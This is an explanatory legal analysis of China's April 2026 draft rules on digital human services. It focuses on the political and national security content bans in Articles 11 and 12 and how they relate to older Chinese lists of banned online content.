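# The ban on political and national security content in China's 2026 draft rules for digital humans

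## The April 2026 draft and the people it would bind

A digital human is a computer-generated figure that looks like a person and can speak, move or hold a conversation on screen. On 3 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家互联网信息办公室), the national internet regulator, published the Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services (Draft for Comment), which would cover services that offer such figures to the Chinese public. Much of the draft concerns the use of people's faces without permission, fraud, misleading sales talk and the protection of children. It would also bar digital humans from spreading content that endangers national security, incites subversion of state power, promotes secession or undermines national unity, according to Reuters' *China moves to regulate digital humans, bans addictive services for children* (2026).

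### What counts as a digital human

The draft's closing chapter defines a digital human as a virtual image that "exists in a non-physical world" and simulates human appearance, according to the English translation in *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (Ma, 2026). The image is made with computer graphics, image processing or AI, is driven by either a real person or computation, and has characteristics "such as voice, behavior, interaction capabilities, or personality".

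This wording excludes humanoid robots, because they exist physically, and chatbots that only write or talk, because they have no human appearance. It probably covers cartoon figures. In *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, a compliance guide for retailers, the lawyer Huang 黄 treats cartoon characters as one of the main types of digital human, alongside figures modelled on entertainers or staff. Since the list of characteristics ends in "or", an avatar with no real personality would presumably still count if it talks.

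When a real person drives a digital figure, motion capture and voice mapping transfer the performer's movements and speech to it in real time. When computation drives it, a model generates the words and gestures, or the figure follows logic that its makers set in advance. The draft covers both kinds, even though a figure driven by a performer need not involve a language model and its words may be entirely the performer's own. Its rule on political speech would therefore apply to people who speak through a digital figure as well as to software that composes its own lines.

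The first digital humans were virtual idols and virtual streamers. Chen 陈 (2026), a law professor at Nankai University, describes in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* how they spread into news presenting, bank customer service, guidance through government services and companionship for patients. Chen attributes the growth to better models, cheaper production and avatars' ability to work around the clock. Huang finds three typical uses in retail: sales livestreams, marketing material such as short videos and posters, and customer service in shops' apps and websites.

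The CAC is writing rules for an industry that other parts of the Chinese state have spent years trying to expand. In *北京市促进数字人产业创新发展行动计划（2022-2025 年）*, Beijing's city government set out to make the capital a centre of digital human innovation and promised "inclusive and prudent" governance.

### Five chapters, 27 articles

The draft is short. The state radio channel Voice of China (中国之声), in *网信办拟出台新规 全流程规范数字虚拟人服务* (2026), lists the draft's five chapters as general provisions, protection of rights, service norms, supervision and legal liability, and supplementary provisions. Articles 11 and 12, the content clauses, contain the political bans and the limits on sexual innuendo, gore and similar material.

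The chapter on rights is mostly about consent. Under Article 7, anyone who uses a person's sensitive personal information to build a digital human must first get that person's separate consent, meaning consent to this particular use. If the person withdraws it, the digital human must be removed. Duan 段, Wang 王 and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that the protection extends to well-known stage names and online names, and that there are rules on the use of dead people's likenesses.

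The draft bans virtual relatives and virtual romantic partners for minors, as well as services that push minors to overspend. According to Tang (2026) in *Digital Human Information Services Regulated*, the list also includes services that promote religion to minors.

Article 13 requires a conspicuous notice containing the words "digital human" (数字人) to stay in the display area for as long as the figure is shown. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, a line of small print at the start of a video would probably not meet this requirement.

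### The four parties

Suppose a clothing brand rents an avatar to sell coats on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. The company that rents it the avatar offers digital human tools to the public, so it is the service provider. The provider licenses its speech engine from another firm, the technical supporter. The brand is the service user because it uses the avatar to publish its sales pitch. Douyin, where the stream appears, is the platform. The viewer is none of these, although people would ordinarily call the viewer the user.

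The line between service users and service providers is not always clear in practice. Huang places most brands among the service users, together with the distributors, marketing firms and talent agencies that may run an avatar for them. But a retailer whose app lets customers create their own avatars may count as a service provider, and may also need a telecommunications licence. Ma counts even a business that only deploys an avatar for customer service as a provider.

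Chinese commentators stress the responsibility of service users more than any other part of this scheme. Yu Xun, a professor at East China University of Political Science and Law, told Voice of China that a few large platforms and providers used to be responsible for complex technologies. Now the tools are easy enough for anyone to create and publish a digital human, so he thinks responsibility has to be shared more widely. Duan and colleagues read the draft as giving users the same responsibilities as providers for disclosing what the figure is, reviewing content and responding to emergencies.

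Chen and Ma disagree about how well the draft divides responsibility. Chen praises it for precisely assigning each of four parties its own share, and sums up the principle as final responsibility for whoever actually controls the digital human. Ma counts only three defined categories, which do not include the platform, and objects that their obligations remain "broadly similar". Ma argues that a firm that supplies infrastructure and has no direct contact with the public should have different obligations from one that shapes what the public sees.

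The articles partly support Ma's complaint. The labelling duty applies to providers, users and platforms, and Article 15, on risk monitoring and record-keeping, applies to both providers and users. Chen's principle of control would help a court or an inspector choose among several responsible parties, but it does not by itself establish how much content review a small brand must do when the provider is already doing some.

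### Opinion or mobilisation capacity

At least one duty depends on whether a business is a provider or only a user. Article 21 requires providers whose services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" to register their algorithms with the CAC, a procedure called algorithm filing. Technical supporters must follow the same procedure. Such services must also undergo a security assessment, according to Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services*.

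The phrase is an official test that the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security defined in 2018. A service meets the test if it offers forums, blogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, public accounts, short video, livestreaming or similar functions. It also meets the test if it gives the public another channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise people to do a particular thing. The test depends on the kind of service, regardless of what people have said on it, so a livestreaming service qualifies even if its hosts talk only about clothing.

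The test now appears across Chinese AI regulation. Xie 解, Ren 任 and Zhou 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, show that it triggers the filing duty for recommendation algorithms and for deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. The April 2026 rules on AI ethics review use a similar phrase to identify projects that need a second review by outside experts, and Duan and colleagues think large-scale virtual presenters could fall under it. Huang remarks that local CAC offices apply the test loosely. He doesn't elaborate, but the remark appears in a list of things to check before hiring a supplier, so it is safer to assume that many services will count.

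### Where the draft stands in Chinese law

Chinese legal texts are ranked, and a lower one may not contradict a higher one. Laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, rank just below the constitution and are passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee. The administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, rank below laws. Departmental rules, which ministries and bodies such as the CAC issue in their own fields, rank below those regulations. Standards rank lower still and supply technical detail. For instance, Beijing's market regulator has drafted a local standard for avatar security, *信息安全 虚拟数字人安全技术要求*.

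The draft would rank as a departmental rule. Its title does not indicate this, because Chinese drafters use "measures" (办法) for rules of more than one rank. The Internet Information Services Measures, for example, whose list of banned content dates from 2000, are a State Council regulation and so outrank anything the CAC can issue alone.

The opening articles are a better clue. The revision of the Internet Information Services Measures that the CAC (2026) released for comment in July cited the Cybersecurity Law "and other laws" as its basis. By contrast, the CAC's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), the departmental rule on deep synthesis, is based on three laws (on cybersecurity, data security and personal information) and on the Measures.

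China has no general AI law, so rules on AI have to borrow their authority from existing laws, as Jia 贾 and Long 龙 (2026) point out about the CAC's draft on human-like AI companions in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*. That draft cited eight laws and regulations, from the Civil Code to the regulations protecting minors online. Chen says the digital human draft works out in detail the principles of the Cybersecurity Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the 2023 interim measures on generative AI. The 2023 measures are a departmental rule, so they can serve as a model for the draft but give it no higher authority. For algorithm filing, the draft refers providers to the procedure in the existing rules on recommendation algorithms.

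### From April to December 2026

The public could comment until 6 May. *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation, has since listed the draft as "processing consultation". In a commentary of 5 August, Chen still urged the authorities to bring the measures into effect soon and spell out the penalties more fully.

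News coverage up to early December 2026 contains no announcement of a final text, so the draft is best treated as a proposal that binds nobody yet. As recently as 1 December, the CAC's director, Zhuang 庄 (2026), wrote in *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* that digital humans are among the new applications widening what regulators have to govern.

Eight months is slow by the CAC's recent pace. Its rules on human-like AI took under four months to go from first draft (27 December 2025) to final text (10 April 2026). Nobody has publicly explained the difference. The July notice on the Internet Information Services Measures shows that the CAC sometimes revises a draft and asks for comments a second time. It could do so here too, and the wording of any article may change before it takes effect.

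### The official case for the rules

*Draft rules to regulate digital human services* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, reports that the authorities first credited digital humans with bringing new momentum to public services, entertainment and marketing. The authorities added that people were also misusing digital humans to impersonate public figures, commit fraud, mislead consumers and violate personal rights.

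Du Cuilan, deputy director of the national computer emergency response centre, made the fullest argument. She wrote that digital humans are "highly deceptive and realistic", which creates a serious risk that people will use them to produce harmful content, spread rumours, incite crime or talk viewers into buying things. In Li's account, she argues that a false statement does more damage when a convincing human face delivers it, because people are more likely to believe it. She also wanted the rules to leave the industry room to grow.

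Reuters reported that an analysis on the CAC's website said the draft would fill a gap in governance and called digital humans a strategic problem for cyberspace security. Zhuang's December article argues more broadly that regulation, which used to deal mainly with content, now has to manage content, conduct and the actors themselves together. The draft fits this description, since many of its articles specify who must do what.

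Existing rules already cover part of the claimed gap. The deep synthesis rules have covered the generation of virtual figures since January 2023, and the Civil Code protects a person's name, image and reputation. In November 2026, with the draft still pending, China News (中新网) reported a crackdown by the cyberspace authorities on AI impersonation of public figures, the first harm on the official list (*网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题*, 2026). So the CAC can evidently act against some of these abuses with its existing powers. The draft's clearer additions are the constant on-screen label, the detailed consent rules and the duties on the service user.

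Officials say little about the political bans in this public case. Du mentions safeguarding national security, along with social ethics and personal rights, but the officials' examples are mostly of shoppers being cheated and people's faces being used without permission. In the reported statements, no one describes an avatar that called for secession or subversion.

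## What Articles 11 and 12 forbid

The draft's two content clauses are Article 11, which lists the forbidden uses of a digital human, and Article 12, which covers milder material that services would have to guard against. Published summaries of Article 11 differ slightly. The fullest in English, Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures* (2026), lists threats to national security, incitement to subvert state power, terrorism and extremism, breaches of core socialist values, obscene or pornographic material, gambling, violence and infringements of other people's rights. It omits secession and national unity, although Reuters reported both. This account is based on these summaries and a Chinese lawyer's paraphrase, not the full official text, so the exact wording and order of the items may differ.

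The draft probably uses the same Chinese phrases for this ban as the final rules on human-like AI, which the CAC and four other government bodies issued a week later. Xinhua's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026) lists the content those rules ban. The first item covers national security, subversion, secession and unity, in the same order as Reuters' account of the draft. Chinese regulators also reuse such formulas with little change from one rule to the next.

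### The political items one by one

The list opens with 危害国家安全, "endanger the security of the state". Content can do this without urging anyone to act. For example, an avatar could endanger security by reading out the location of a military unit. The rules on human-like AI have a longer version, which protects the state's "security, honour and interests" (国家安全、荣誉和利益). Neither English summary of the draft mentions honour or interests. If Article 11 includes those words, an avatar that mocked the national anthem could break the rule without threatening state security.

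The next item is 煽动颠覆国家政权, "incite the subversion of state power". It has a narrower target, the people and institutions that govern China, and it applies only to urging others on. The rules on human-like AI follow it immediately with 推翻社会主义制度, "overthrow the socialist system", and the two phrases are a fixed pair in the Criminal Law. The summaries of the draft mention only subversion, perhaps to save space. The second phrase would widen the ban, since a person can attack a system without attacking anyone in office, for instance by calling for all land in China to be privatized.

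The next item, 煽动分裂国家 ("incite the splitting of the country"), is about which territory belongs to China rather than who governs it. Someone could call for Tibet's independence without having a view on who should rule in Beijing. Reuters' version has "promotes" secession, but 煽动 means "incite". People can promote an idea, for example by praising it in a history lecture, without urging anyone to act on it. If the draft follows the usual formula, Reuters' wording makes this item sound broader than it is.

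The item on terrorism and extremism (恐怖主义、极端主义) is wider in that respect. Chinese content rules usually use the verb 宣扬, "advocate" or "propagate", which would cover praise for an attack that happened years ago. The item also doesn't require the state to be the target.

The core socialist values (社会主义核心价值观) are twelve values that the Communist Party adopted in 2012: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness. A ban on content that violates them covers far more than threats to the state. An inspector could use it against content that fits none of the other banned categories, and a provider would find it hard to prove the inspector wrong.

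The next items cover obscenity, gambling and violence, and then the rights of other people. Huang, summarising Articles 11, 12 and 18 together, says the draft also bans conduct such as false promotion, malicious inducement to spend and telecom fraud. Liu Xiaochun, who directs a centre for internet law at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Voice of China that the draft also deals with the use of digital humans to get past face or voice recognition and to register illicit accounts. In these cases, imitating a person makes the abuse possible. The political items have no such connection with faces or voices and could apply word for word to a written post.

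The rules on human-like AI end with a catch-all ban on any other activity that violates laws, administrative regulations or state provisions. The summaries of Article 11 include no such ban. Its absence would change little, because content that is illegal under another law stays illegal when an avatar delivers it. Similarly, Huang says that a company using a digital human in a regulated industry, such as medicine, education or games, must still follow that industry's rules.

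None of the summaries mentions an exception for news, teaching, fiction or satire. If a virtual newsreader quoted a separatist slogan in a report on a trial, its operator would have to argue that reporting the slogan does not "incite" people to follow it. That argument would not work for items that lack the word "incite", such as those on national security or core socialist values.

### Which kind of national unity

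"National unity" can translate two different terms in Chinese law. One is 国家统一, the unity of the state, meaning that all the territory China claims belongs to a single country. Chinese officials also use 统一 for unification with Taiwan. The other is 民族团结, solidarity among China's 56 officially recognised ethnic groups. Translators have often rendered this as "national unity" because 民族 can mean either a nation or an ethnic group.

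Chinese law treats the unity of the state and ethnic solidarity as separate concepts. Article 52 of the constitution names each one and obliges citizens to safeguard both. The list of banned online content that dates from 2000 also separates them. It includes the unity of the state in the same item as subversion, and ethnic solidarity in the same item as ethnic hatred and discrimination.

Reuters' phrase almost certainly means the unity of the state. It comes directly after secession, as 破坏国家统一 ("undermine the unity of the state") does in both the rules on human-like AI and the Criminal Law. Ethnic solidarity is normally paired with ethnic hatred, and that pair does not appear in any summary of the draft.

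So it remains uncertain whether Article 11 also protects ethnic solidarity. An avatar that stirred up hatred between ethnic groups would break the law either way. CGTN (2026), the international arm of China's state television, reports that the draft is based on laws and regulations including the Internet Information Services Measures, which contain the list from 2000. But the answer would affect how the draft classifies an ethnic slur. If Article 11 covers ethnic solidarity, the slur is illegal content. Otherwise, the closest fit in the draft may be the milder Article 12, which covers incitement to discrimination.

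### Generating as well as spreading

The draft would ban generating this content as well as spreading it, though Reuters described only a ban on spreading. Digital Policy Alert says the ban covers "generation or dissemination", and Huang's Chinese paraphrase uses the same two verbs, 生成 (generate) and 传播 (disseminate).

Suppose a customer privately asks the clothing brand's customer service avatar whether Tibet should be independent, and the avatar says that it should and that the customer ought to join the cause. If the draft banned only spreading such content, the provider could argue that a reply to one person is not dissemination. But the draft also bans generating it, so the breach is complete once the avatar has produced the answer.

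In Xinhua's account, by contrast, the content items in the rules on human-like AI use only the verb "generate", which suits services whose conversations are mostly private. Under the revision of the Internet Information Services Measures that the CAC released for comment in July, providers and users may not make, copy, publish or spread (制作、复制、发布、传播) information that contains illegal content, according to CCTV's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026). "Make" would presumably also cover an avatar's private answer, but "generate" more easily fits a sentence that the software composed unprompted, which a company could deny having "made".

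The draft applies to services offered to the public in China, so it covers private conversations with a digital human if anyone can download the app. A bank that used an avatar only to train its own staff would probably fall outside the draft. A Chinese brand whose avatar sold coats only to viewers abroad also seems to fall outside it, since Huang describes a provider as serving the public within the country. Other Chinese law would still apply to both companies.

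Avatars with a human performer behind them fit the verb less well, because software generates the figure and perhaps the voice, but the performer chooses the words. This makes no difference in a live broadcast, where the performer is spreading the content anyway, but it could matter for a rehearsal that nobody broadcasts. The wording in the summaries supports two readings of such a case. An official could say that the system had generated a video of a digital human calling for secession, and the performer could reply that it had generated only a face.

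### Who would have to comply

Huang paraphrases the ban as a rule that digital human services "must not be used" to generate or spread the listed content, without specifying who must comply. A ban worded this way would apply to whoever uses the avatar for that purpose. For a scripted livestream, that is the brand, as service user, and anyone it hires to run the stream. If the avatar composes its own lines, the provider that operates the model is at least as likely a target.

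By contrast, Article 12 applies to providers and users, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary. Platforms have a separate duty to review content, manage accounts and deal promptly with illegal and harmful information. Ma notes that providers must sign agreements with their technical supporters and users that settle who is responsible for content security. A technical supporter, such as the firm that licenses the speech engine, might therefore owe its customer a contractual duty to filter political content, even where the content clauses do not name it.

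It is less clear whether a customer using the app counts as a service user. Someone who only asks a question and reads the answer does not. But the draft's definition covers anyone who uses digital human services to produce, reproduce or publish information, which arguably includes a customer who persuades the avatar to give a separatist speech, records it and posts the clip. Once the clip is online, the general rules on internet content apply to that customer in any case.

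### Article 12 as a duty to take measures

Article 12 covers undesirable content, the lower tier. Digital Policy Alert mentions sexual innuendo, bloodshed, horror, cruelty and incitement to discrimination. Huang's list is similar but adds sexual provocation. It also ends with 等 ("and so on"), so the article may cover more than the summaries include.

English-language accounts differ on how binding this is. Reuters wrote that providers are "advised" to resist such content, while Digital Policy Alert wrote that they are "required to take measures". The Chinese text in Huang supports Digital Policy Alert. It reads 应采取措施防范和抵制, "shall take measures to guard against and resist", and 应 is the ordinary word for an obligation in Chinese legal writing. When Chinese officials only want to recommend something, they write 鼓励, "encourage", as in the rules on human-like AI, which encourage providers to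 expand into care for the elderly. Chinese companies also know the wording of Article 12 already, because the CAC's 2019 provisions on online content impose the same duty on people who make content, in nearly the same words.

"Advised" does, however, reflect that the duty in Article 12 is softer than the one in Article 11. Providers and users must take measures, and the measures may fail. A provider that filters its avatar's scripts and employs reviewers but still lets through one lewd joke has a reasonable case that it complied. Under Article 11, a single prohibited sentence is a breach, however good the filters were. Digital Policy Alert's "prevent" slightly overstates the Article 12 duty, since 防范 means taking precautions.

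Huang's summary blurs this distinction. It first says that digital humans may not generate or spread "illegal and undesirable information" (违法和不良信息), which would ban both tiers, and then describes the duty to guard against undesirable content. The first statement is probably shorthand, because Chinese lawyers use the phrase as a set expression for everything that content rules cover. A separate article on precautions would also have little purpose if Article 11 had already banned the same material.

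The line between the tiers is unclear in places. Digital Policy Alert's version of Article 11 includes violence, while Huang lists "bloody violence" under Article 12, the lower tier. The most likely explanation is that Article 11 covers content that encourages violence and Article 12 covers gruesome images. Similarly, a joke can be suggestive without being pornographic, and a provider would have to guess how an inspector would classify it.

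The lower tier may be stricter for avatars with large followings. CCTV reports that the July revision would forbid influential public accounts from making or spreading any undesirable content. If both texts pass as drafted, the operator of a famous virtual streamer could face an outright ban on material that a small shop with an avatar would only have to guard against.

### Five things an avatar might say

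Applied to the brand's avatar, the two articles give a clear result for three of the following remarks and leave two open.

| The avatar's words | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Xinjiang should be its own country. Come and join us." | Banned | Incites secession |
| "Never buy from people in Henan. They all cheat." | Undesirable | Incites discrimination |
| "This coat is 80 per cent wool." | Allowed, if true | No item applies |
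| "We ship to twelve countries, from Japan to Taiwan." | No clear answer | Contradicts China's territorial claim but urges nothing |
| "The city warned people about the flood too late." | No clear answer | Fits no item well, but no exception protects it |

Whether the ban covers the remark about Taiwan depends on how much of the phrase 煽动分裂国家、破坏国家统一 the verb "incite" governs. It may govern both halves, so that the ban covers inciting people to split the country and inciting them to undermine its unity. On that reading, a careless list of countries would not break the rule, because it incites nobody. If "incite" governs only the first half, content that undermines unity is banned even if it incites nobody, which is how Reuters' English reads. Companies would be wise to assume this stricter reading. In January 2018 Shanghai's cyberspace authorities made the hotel group Marriott close its Chinese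 website and app for a week because a customer questionnaire had listed Tibet, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan as countries, although it had not urged anyone to do anything.

The complaint about the flood is ordinary criticism of a local government. It does not call for anyone's overthrow and, on a natural reading, does not endanger security. But an official who wanted it removed could invoke core socialist values, which include harmony, or dispute the facts and call it a rumour. The 2019 provisions also treat "improper" comment on disasters as undesirable, and the open-ended list in Article 12 may cover that too. A cautious brand would cut the line from the script, however a court might eventually rule.

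The remark about Henan, a province whose people are a common target of regional prejudice in China, most clearly belongs in the lower tier. The same remark about Uyghurs or Tibetans could fall in the banned tier, because it would raise the unsettled question of ethnic solidarity.

Even the coat can cause trouble if the avatar says, "I wore it all winter and never felt cold," because an avatar cannot wear a coat or feel cold. In November 2026 a district market regulator in Guangzhou fined the company behind Fang Taozi (方桃子), the AI-generated heroine of a short drama, 68,288 yuan over an advertisement for coloured contact lenses. The avatar had told her more than 400,000 followers that she had worn the lenses for a day and found them comfortable. Qianlong's *“方桃子”被罚，企业运营AI虚拟人广告的边界在哪？* (2026) explains that the regulator treated this as inventing the effects of using a product, and that the company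 had also broken the rules on advertising medical devices.

The regulator needed only the Advertising Law to impose the fine, and the draft's ban on false promotion adds little to existing law, as the Mondaq briefing observes. The case is more useful for showing who is responsible for what an avatar says in the first person. The regulator fined the operating company, which had both produced and published the advertisement, although some people had argued that advertising law could not apply to a figure that is not a person, or that only the lens brand should pay. If officials applied the same reasoning to the remark on Xinjiang, they would look for whoever wrote the line, ran the model or broadcast the stream.

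## The general list of banned online content, from 2000 to the 2026 revision

If the clothing brand's avatar urged viewers to help Xinjiang secede, the brand would break Chinese law even if the draft never took effect. Older rules already forbid the same message in a typed post or an ordinary video. China has several overlapping lists of banned online content, and they describe the political offences in two different ways.

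### The nine items of 2000

The State Council issued the Internet Information Services Measures on 25 September 2000. Article 15 forbids providers of internet information services to make, copy, publish or spread content that:

1. opposes the basic principles laid down in the constitution;
2. endangers state security, leaks state secrets, subverts state power or undermines the unity of the state;
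3. harms the honour and interests of the state;
4. incites ethnic hatred or discrimination, or undermines ethnic solidarity;
5. undermines state policy on religion, or promotes cults and feudal superstition;
6. spreads rumours, disturbs social order or undermines social stability;
7. spreads obscenity, pornography, gambling, violence, murder or terror, or abets crime;
8. insults or defames other people, or infringes their lawful rights;
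9. falls under any other ban in laws or administrative regulations.

The Measures do not define the "basic principles" in item 1. Since 2018, Article 1 of the constitution has called the Communist Party's leadership the defining feature of Chinese socialism. An official could therefore use item 1 against an essay in favour of multi-party elections, even if the essay posed no threat to security.

Item 2 covers content that itself subverts state power or undermines the unity of the state. It does not contain the word "incite", so an official who relies on it need not show that the author urged anyone to act. The Ministry of Public Security had used different wording in its December 1997 rules on internet security, which forbade inciting people to subvert state power, overthrow the socialist system or split the country, in words close to those of the Criminal Law. Chinese internet rules have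 drawn on both versions ever since.

Article 15 binds only providers, but on the same day the State Council issued the Telecommunications Regulations, which applied the same nine items to every organisation and individual using a telecommunications network. A company that posted banned material on someone else's website therefore broke the rules too.

Under Article 16 of the Measures, a provider must stop transmitting another person's post, keep a record of it and report it to the authorities only if the post "obviously" (明显) falls within the list.

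### The Cybersecurity Law's version

The Cybersecurity Law, which the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress passed on 7 November 2016, has a shorter list in the second paragraph of Article 12. The law outranks the Measures and applies to "any individual or organisation" that uses a network. Its list names activities rather than kinds of content, but most of the activities are forms of speech.

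The political part returns to the 1997 formula. Nobody may use a network to endanger the state's security, honour and interests, to incite others to subvert state power, overthrow the socialist system or split the country, or to undermine national unity. The list also bans advocating terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred or ethnic discrimination, along with violent and obscene material, false information that disturbs economic or social order, and infringements of other people's rights.

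Some of the items from 2000 are missing, including the constitution's basic principles, state secrets, religious policy and gambling. Omitting them did not make the banned content legal, because the Measures stayed in force and other laws cover several of these subjects.

The list is now in Article 13 because the amended law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, added a new Article 3 on the Party's leadership of cybersecurity work and renumbered the articles after it. The amendment did not change the list. Commentaries written before 2026 cite the list as Article 12, which is easy to confuse with the draft's own Article 12 on undesirable content.

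### The 2020 provisions and the two tiers

The distinction between illegal and undesirable content comes from the CAC's provisions on online content, a departmental rule issued in December 2019 that took effect on 1 March 2020. Article 6 forbids content producers to make, copy or publish illegal content, and Article 7 requires them to guard against undesirable content. A content producer is anyone who makes, copies or publishes content online, so the term includes a brand that streams with an avatar.

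Article 1 of the provisions cites both the Cybersecurity Law and the Measures as its basis. But for subversion and unity, the CAC copied the 2000 wording, which does not include "incite" or mention the socialist system, even though the Cybersecurity Law had been in force for more than two years. The CAC added an item on terrorism and extremism, and another on distorting or denying the deeds of heroes and martyrs, after China passed a law in 2018 to protect their reputation.

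Article 7 has nine items of its own:

- exaggerated headlines that do not match the content;
- hype about affairs and scandals;
- improper comment on disasters;
- sexual innuendo;
- gore, horror and cruelty;
- incitement to discriminate against groups or regions;
- vulgarity;
- material that might lead minors into dangerous imitation or bad habits;
- anything else that harms the online environment.

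Article 12 of the draft matches the fourth, fifth and sixth of these. Digital Policy Alert lists them in the same order, so the CAC probably copied them together. The other six items still apply to a brand with an avatar, because the brand remains a content producer. For example, an exaggerated title on its livestream would count as undesirable even if the draft's list doesn't cover it.

Platforms likewise may not spread illegal content, and they must keep undesirable content off prominent places such as home pages and lists of trending topics.

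### What the July 2026 revision would change

The CAC first published a revision of the Measures for comment in January 2021. It opened a second round by a notice of 3 July 2026, with a text that it and other departments had revised to reflect the amended Cybersecurity Law and public comments. MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026) describes how the Measures grew from 27 articles to 94, and from narrow market-access rules to rules covering the whole life of an online service.

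The comment period closed on 2 August. The CAC cannot finalize the revision alone, because only the State Council can issue an administrative regulation. There is no sign of a final version as of early December 2026, so the 2000 list presumably still applies.

The new list, in Article 24, also has nine items, but they are much longer. The first combines items 1 to 3 of the old list, using terms from the Cybersecurity Law. It now refers to "inciting" subversion and adds the overthrow of the socialist system and the splitting of the country. The bans concerning the constitution's basic principles and state secrets remain.

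The revision would also add an item on inciting illegal gatherings, associations, marches or demonstrations. The *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2005, English version by DigiChina) had a similar ban for online news services, and the revision would extend it to everyone online. The protection of heroes and martyrs would expand to include the honour of serving soldiers and veterans. The item on ethnic hatred would replace "incite" with "advocate" (宣扬), which covers praise as well as calls to action. The same item would also protect social morality and "fine traditional Chinese culture".

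The item on rumours changes to cover "false or misleading" information that disturbs economic or social order. An accurate statement can mislead by what it leaves out. If the brand's avatar complained that the city had warned people about a flood too late, the complaint could be true and still fall under this item, provided officials also found that it disturbed order.

Article 25 of the revision would also add political material to the category of undesirable content. It names hype about major policies, emergencies and important legal cases, along with material that may harm minors. An avatar that kept talking about a flood to hold its audience might fall under this heading, even if each remark was harmless. The revision would also raise the general duty to guard against undesirable content from a departmental rule to a State Council regulation.

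#### A comma and the unity of the state

The draft leaves open whether content can undermine the unity of the state without inciting anyone, and the July revision bears on that question through its punctuation. Chinese uses an enumeration comma (、) between the members of a close list and an ordinary comma (，) for a longer break. The Cybersecurity Law has 煽动分裂国家、破坏国家统一, with the enumeration comma, which suggests that "incite" governs both "split the state" and "undermine the unity of the state". The revision has an ordinary comma there, so "undermine the unity of the state" looks more like a separate ban. A shipping list that treats Taiwan as a country would be easier to bring under a separate ban.

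Not much can be concluded from this. The revision also has an ordinary comma between subversion and the overthrow of the socialist system, and a ban on content that itself overthrows a system makes little literal sense. The drafters may have meant "incite" to carry over in both cases. But the list of 2000 forbids content that "subverts state power", which is just as odd, and officials have worked with that wording for 26 years.

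The enumeration comma has not protected companies so far either. Officials in Shanghai investigated Marriott on suspicion of breaking the Cybersecurity Law and the Advertising Law. Even if they accepted that the questionnaire incited nobody, they could still rely on the Cybersecurity Law's wording about the state's "honour and interests".

#### Who would have to act

Article 24 of the revision would bind both users and providers of internet services. Since 2000, this has required two texts, the Measures and the Telecommunications Regulations. Article 25 binds only providers.

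Article 27 drops the word "obviously". A provider that found banned content would have to stop transmitting it at once, delete or block it, restrict or close the account, keep records and report to the authorities. The same steps apply to undesirable content that breaches Article 25. A provider would thus have some leeway before it noticed undesirable content, such as a lewd joke, but very little afterwards.

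Article 30 forbids anyone to provide technology, software, advertising or payment services to a person they know to be spreading banned or undesirable content. The draft's content clauses may not name technical supporters, such as the firm that supplies an avatar's speech engine, but this article would cover them once they knew what their customer was doing. It requires actual knowledge (明知), so a supplier that didn't know would not violate it.

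Article 29 would let the authorities take "necessary measures" under other laws against a foreign organisation that spread listed content and harmed China's security or public interests. A separatist group running an avatar from overseas would be an obvious target, although Chinese officials would have trouble collecting a fine from it.

CCTV asked two legal scholars about the revision. Wang Limei, of the China University of Political Science and Law, expected it to push platforms to spend more on content review instead of relying on safe-harbour rules, which excuse a platform from liability if it removes material on request. Zhi Zhenfeng, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, stressed a planned blacklist that would restrict serious offenders or shut them out of the industry. He said offenders can currently continue under a new company's name. Exclusion could cost a business that rents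 out avatars more than any fine.

### Rules for the agencies behind popular accounts

Many successful accounts in China have a talent agency, known as a multi-channel network, that plans, produces and promotes their posts. Five government bodies led by the CAC adopted rules for these agencies on 29 May 2026, and the rules took effect on 1 September, according to Digital Policy Alert. The first draft had come out more than 16 months before adoption, in January 2025. The digital human draft has been pending for eight months, which is less unusual than a comparison with the human-like AI rules suggests.

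The technology news site TMTPost reported when the rules took effect that they cover the agencies and the operators of the accounts those agencies have signed. The reported definition does not exempt avatar accounts. Huang counts these agencies among the likely service users under the draft, so an agency that ran the clothing brand's avatar account could come under both sets of rules.

The bans described in published coverage concern tactics for winning attention. *China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules* (Zheng, 2026) mentions passing off old news as new, inventing topics that mislead readers, posting false or unfounded claims and "maliciously collecting and rehashing negative information". *Provisions for the Administration of Multi-Channel Distribution Services for Online Information Content* (Mok, 2026) adds a ban on using deepfakes to cause confusion. Subversion and secession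 do not appear in this coverage, and they hardly need to be in the rules, since the general list already applies to every signed account.

The rules still have political consequences. The CAC said people used such tactics to stir up public emotion, social antagonism and regional discrimination. An avatar account might, for example, publish a weekly round-up of complaints about local governments. Each complaint might be true, and no single one would incite anyone. But an official could call the round-up a malicious collection of negative information, and the outcome would depend largely on what "malicious" means. No item on the general list fits such a round-up so closely.

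An agency would also need a licence for its avatar to present news. Mok notes that the rules require agencies to hold the relevant licence before they work in internet news, audiovisual programmes, publishing or performance brokerage.

### Which list the draft follows

CGTN names both the Cybersecurity Law and the Measures among the draft's legal bases, so we can tell which one the CAC followed only from the draft's wording. Biometric Update's *China’s draft rules on AI ‘virtual humans’ target biometric deepfakes* fills some of the gaps in the accounts by Reuters and Digital Policy Alert. It reports that the draft also bans content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system or advocates "historical nihilism", the Party's term for views of history that contradict the official one.

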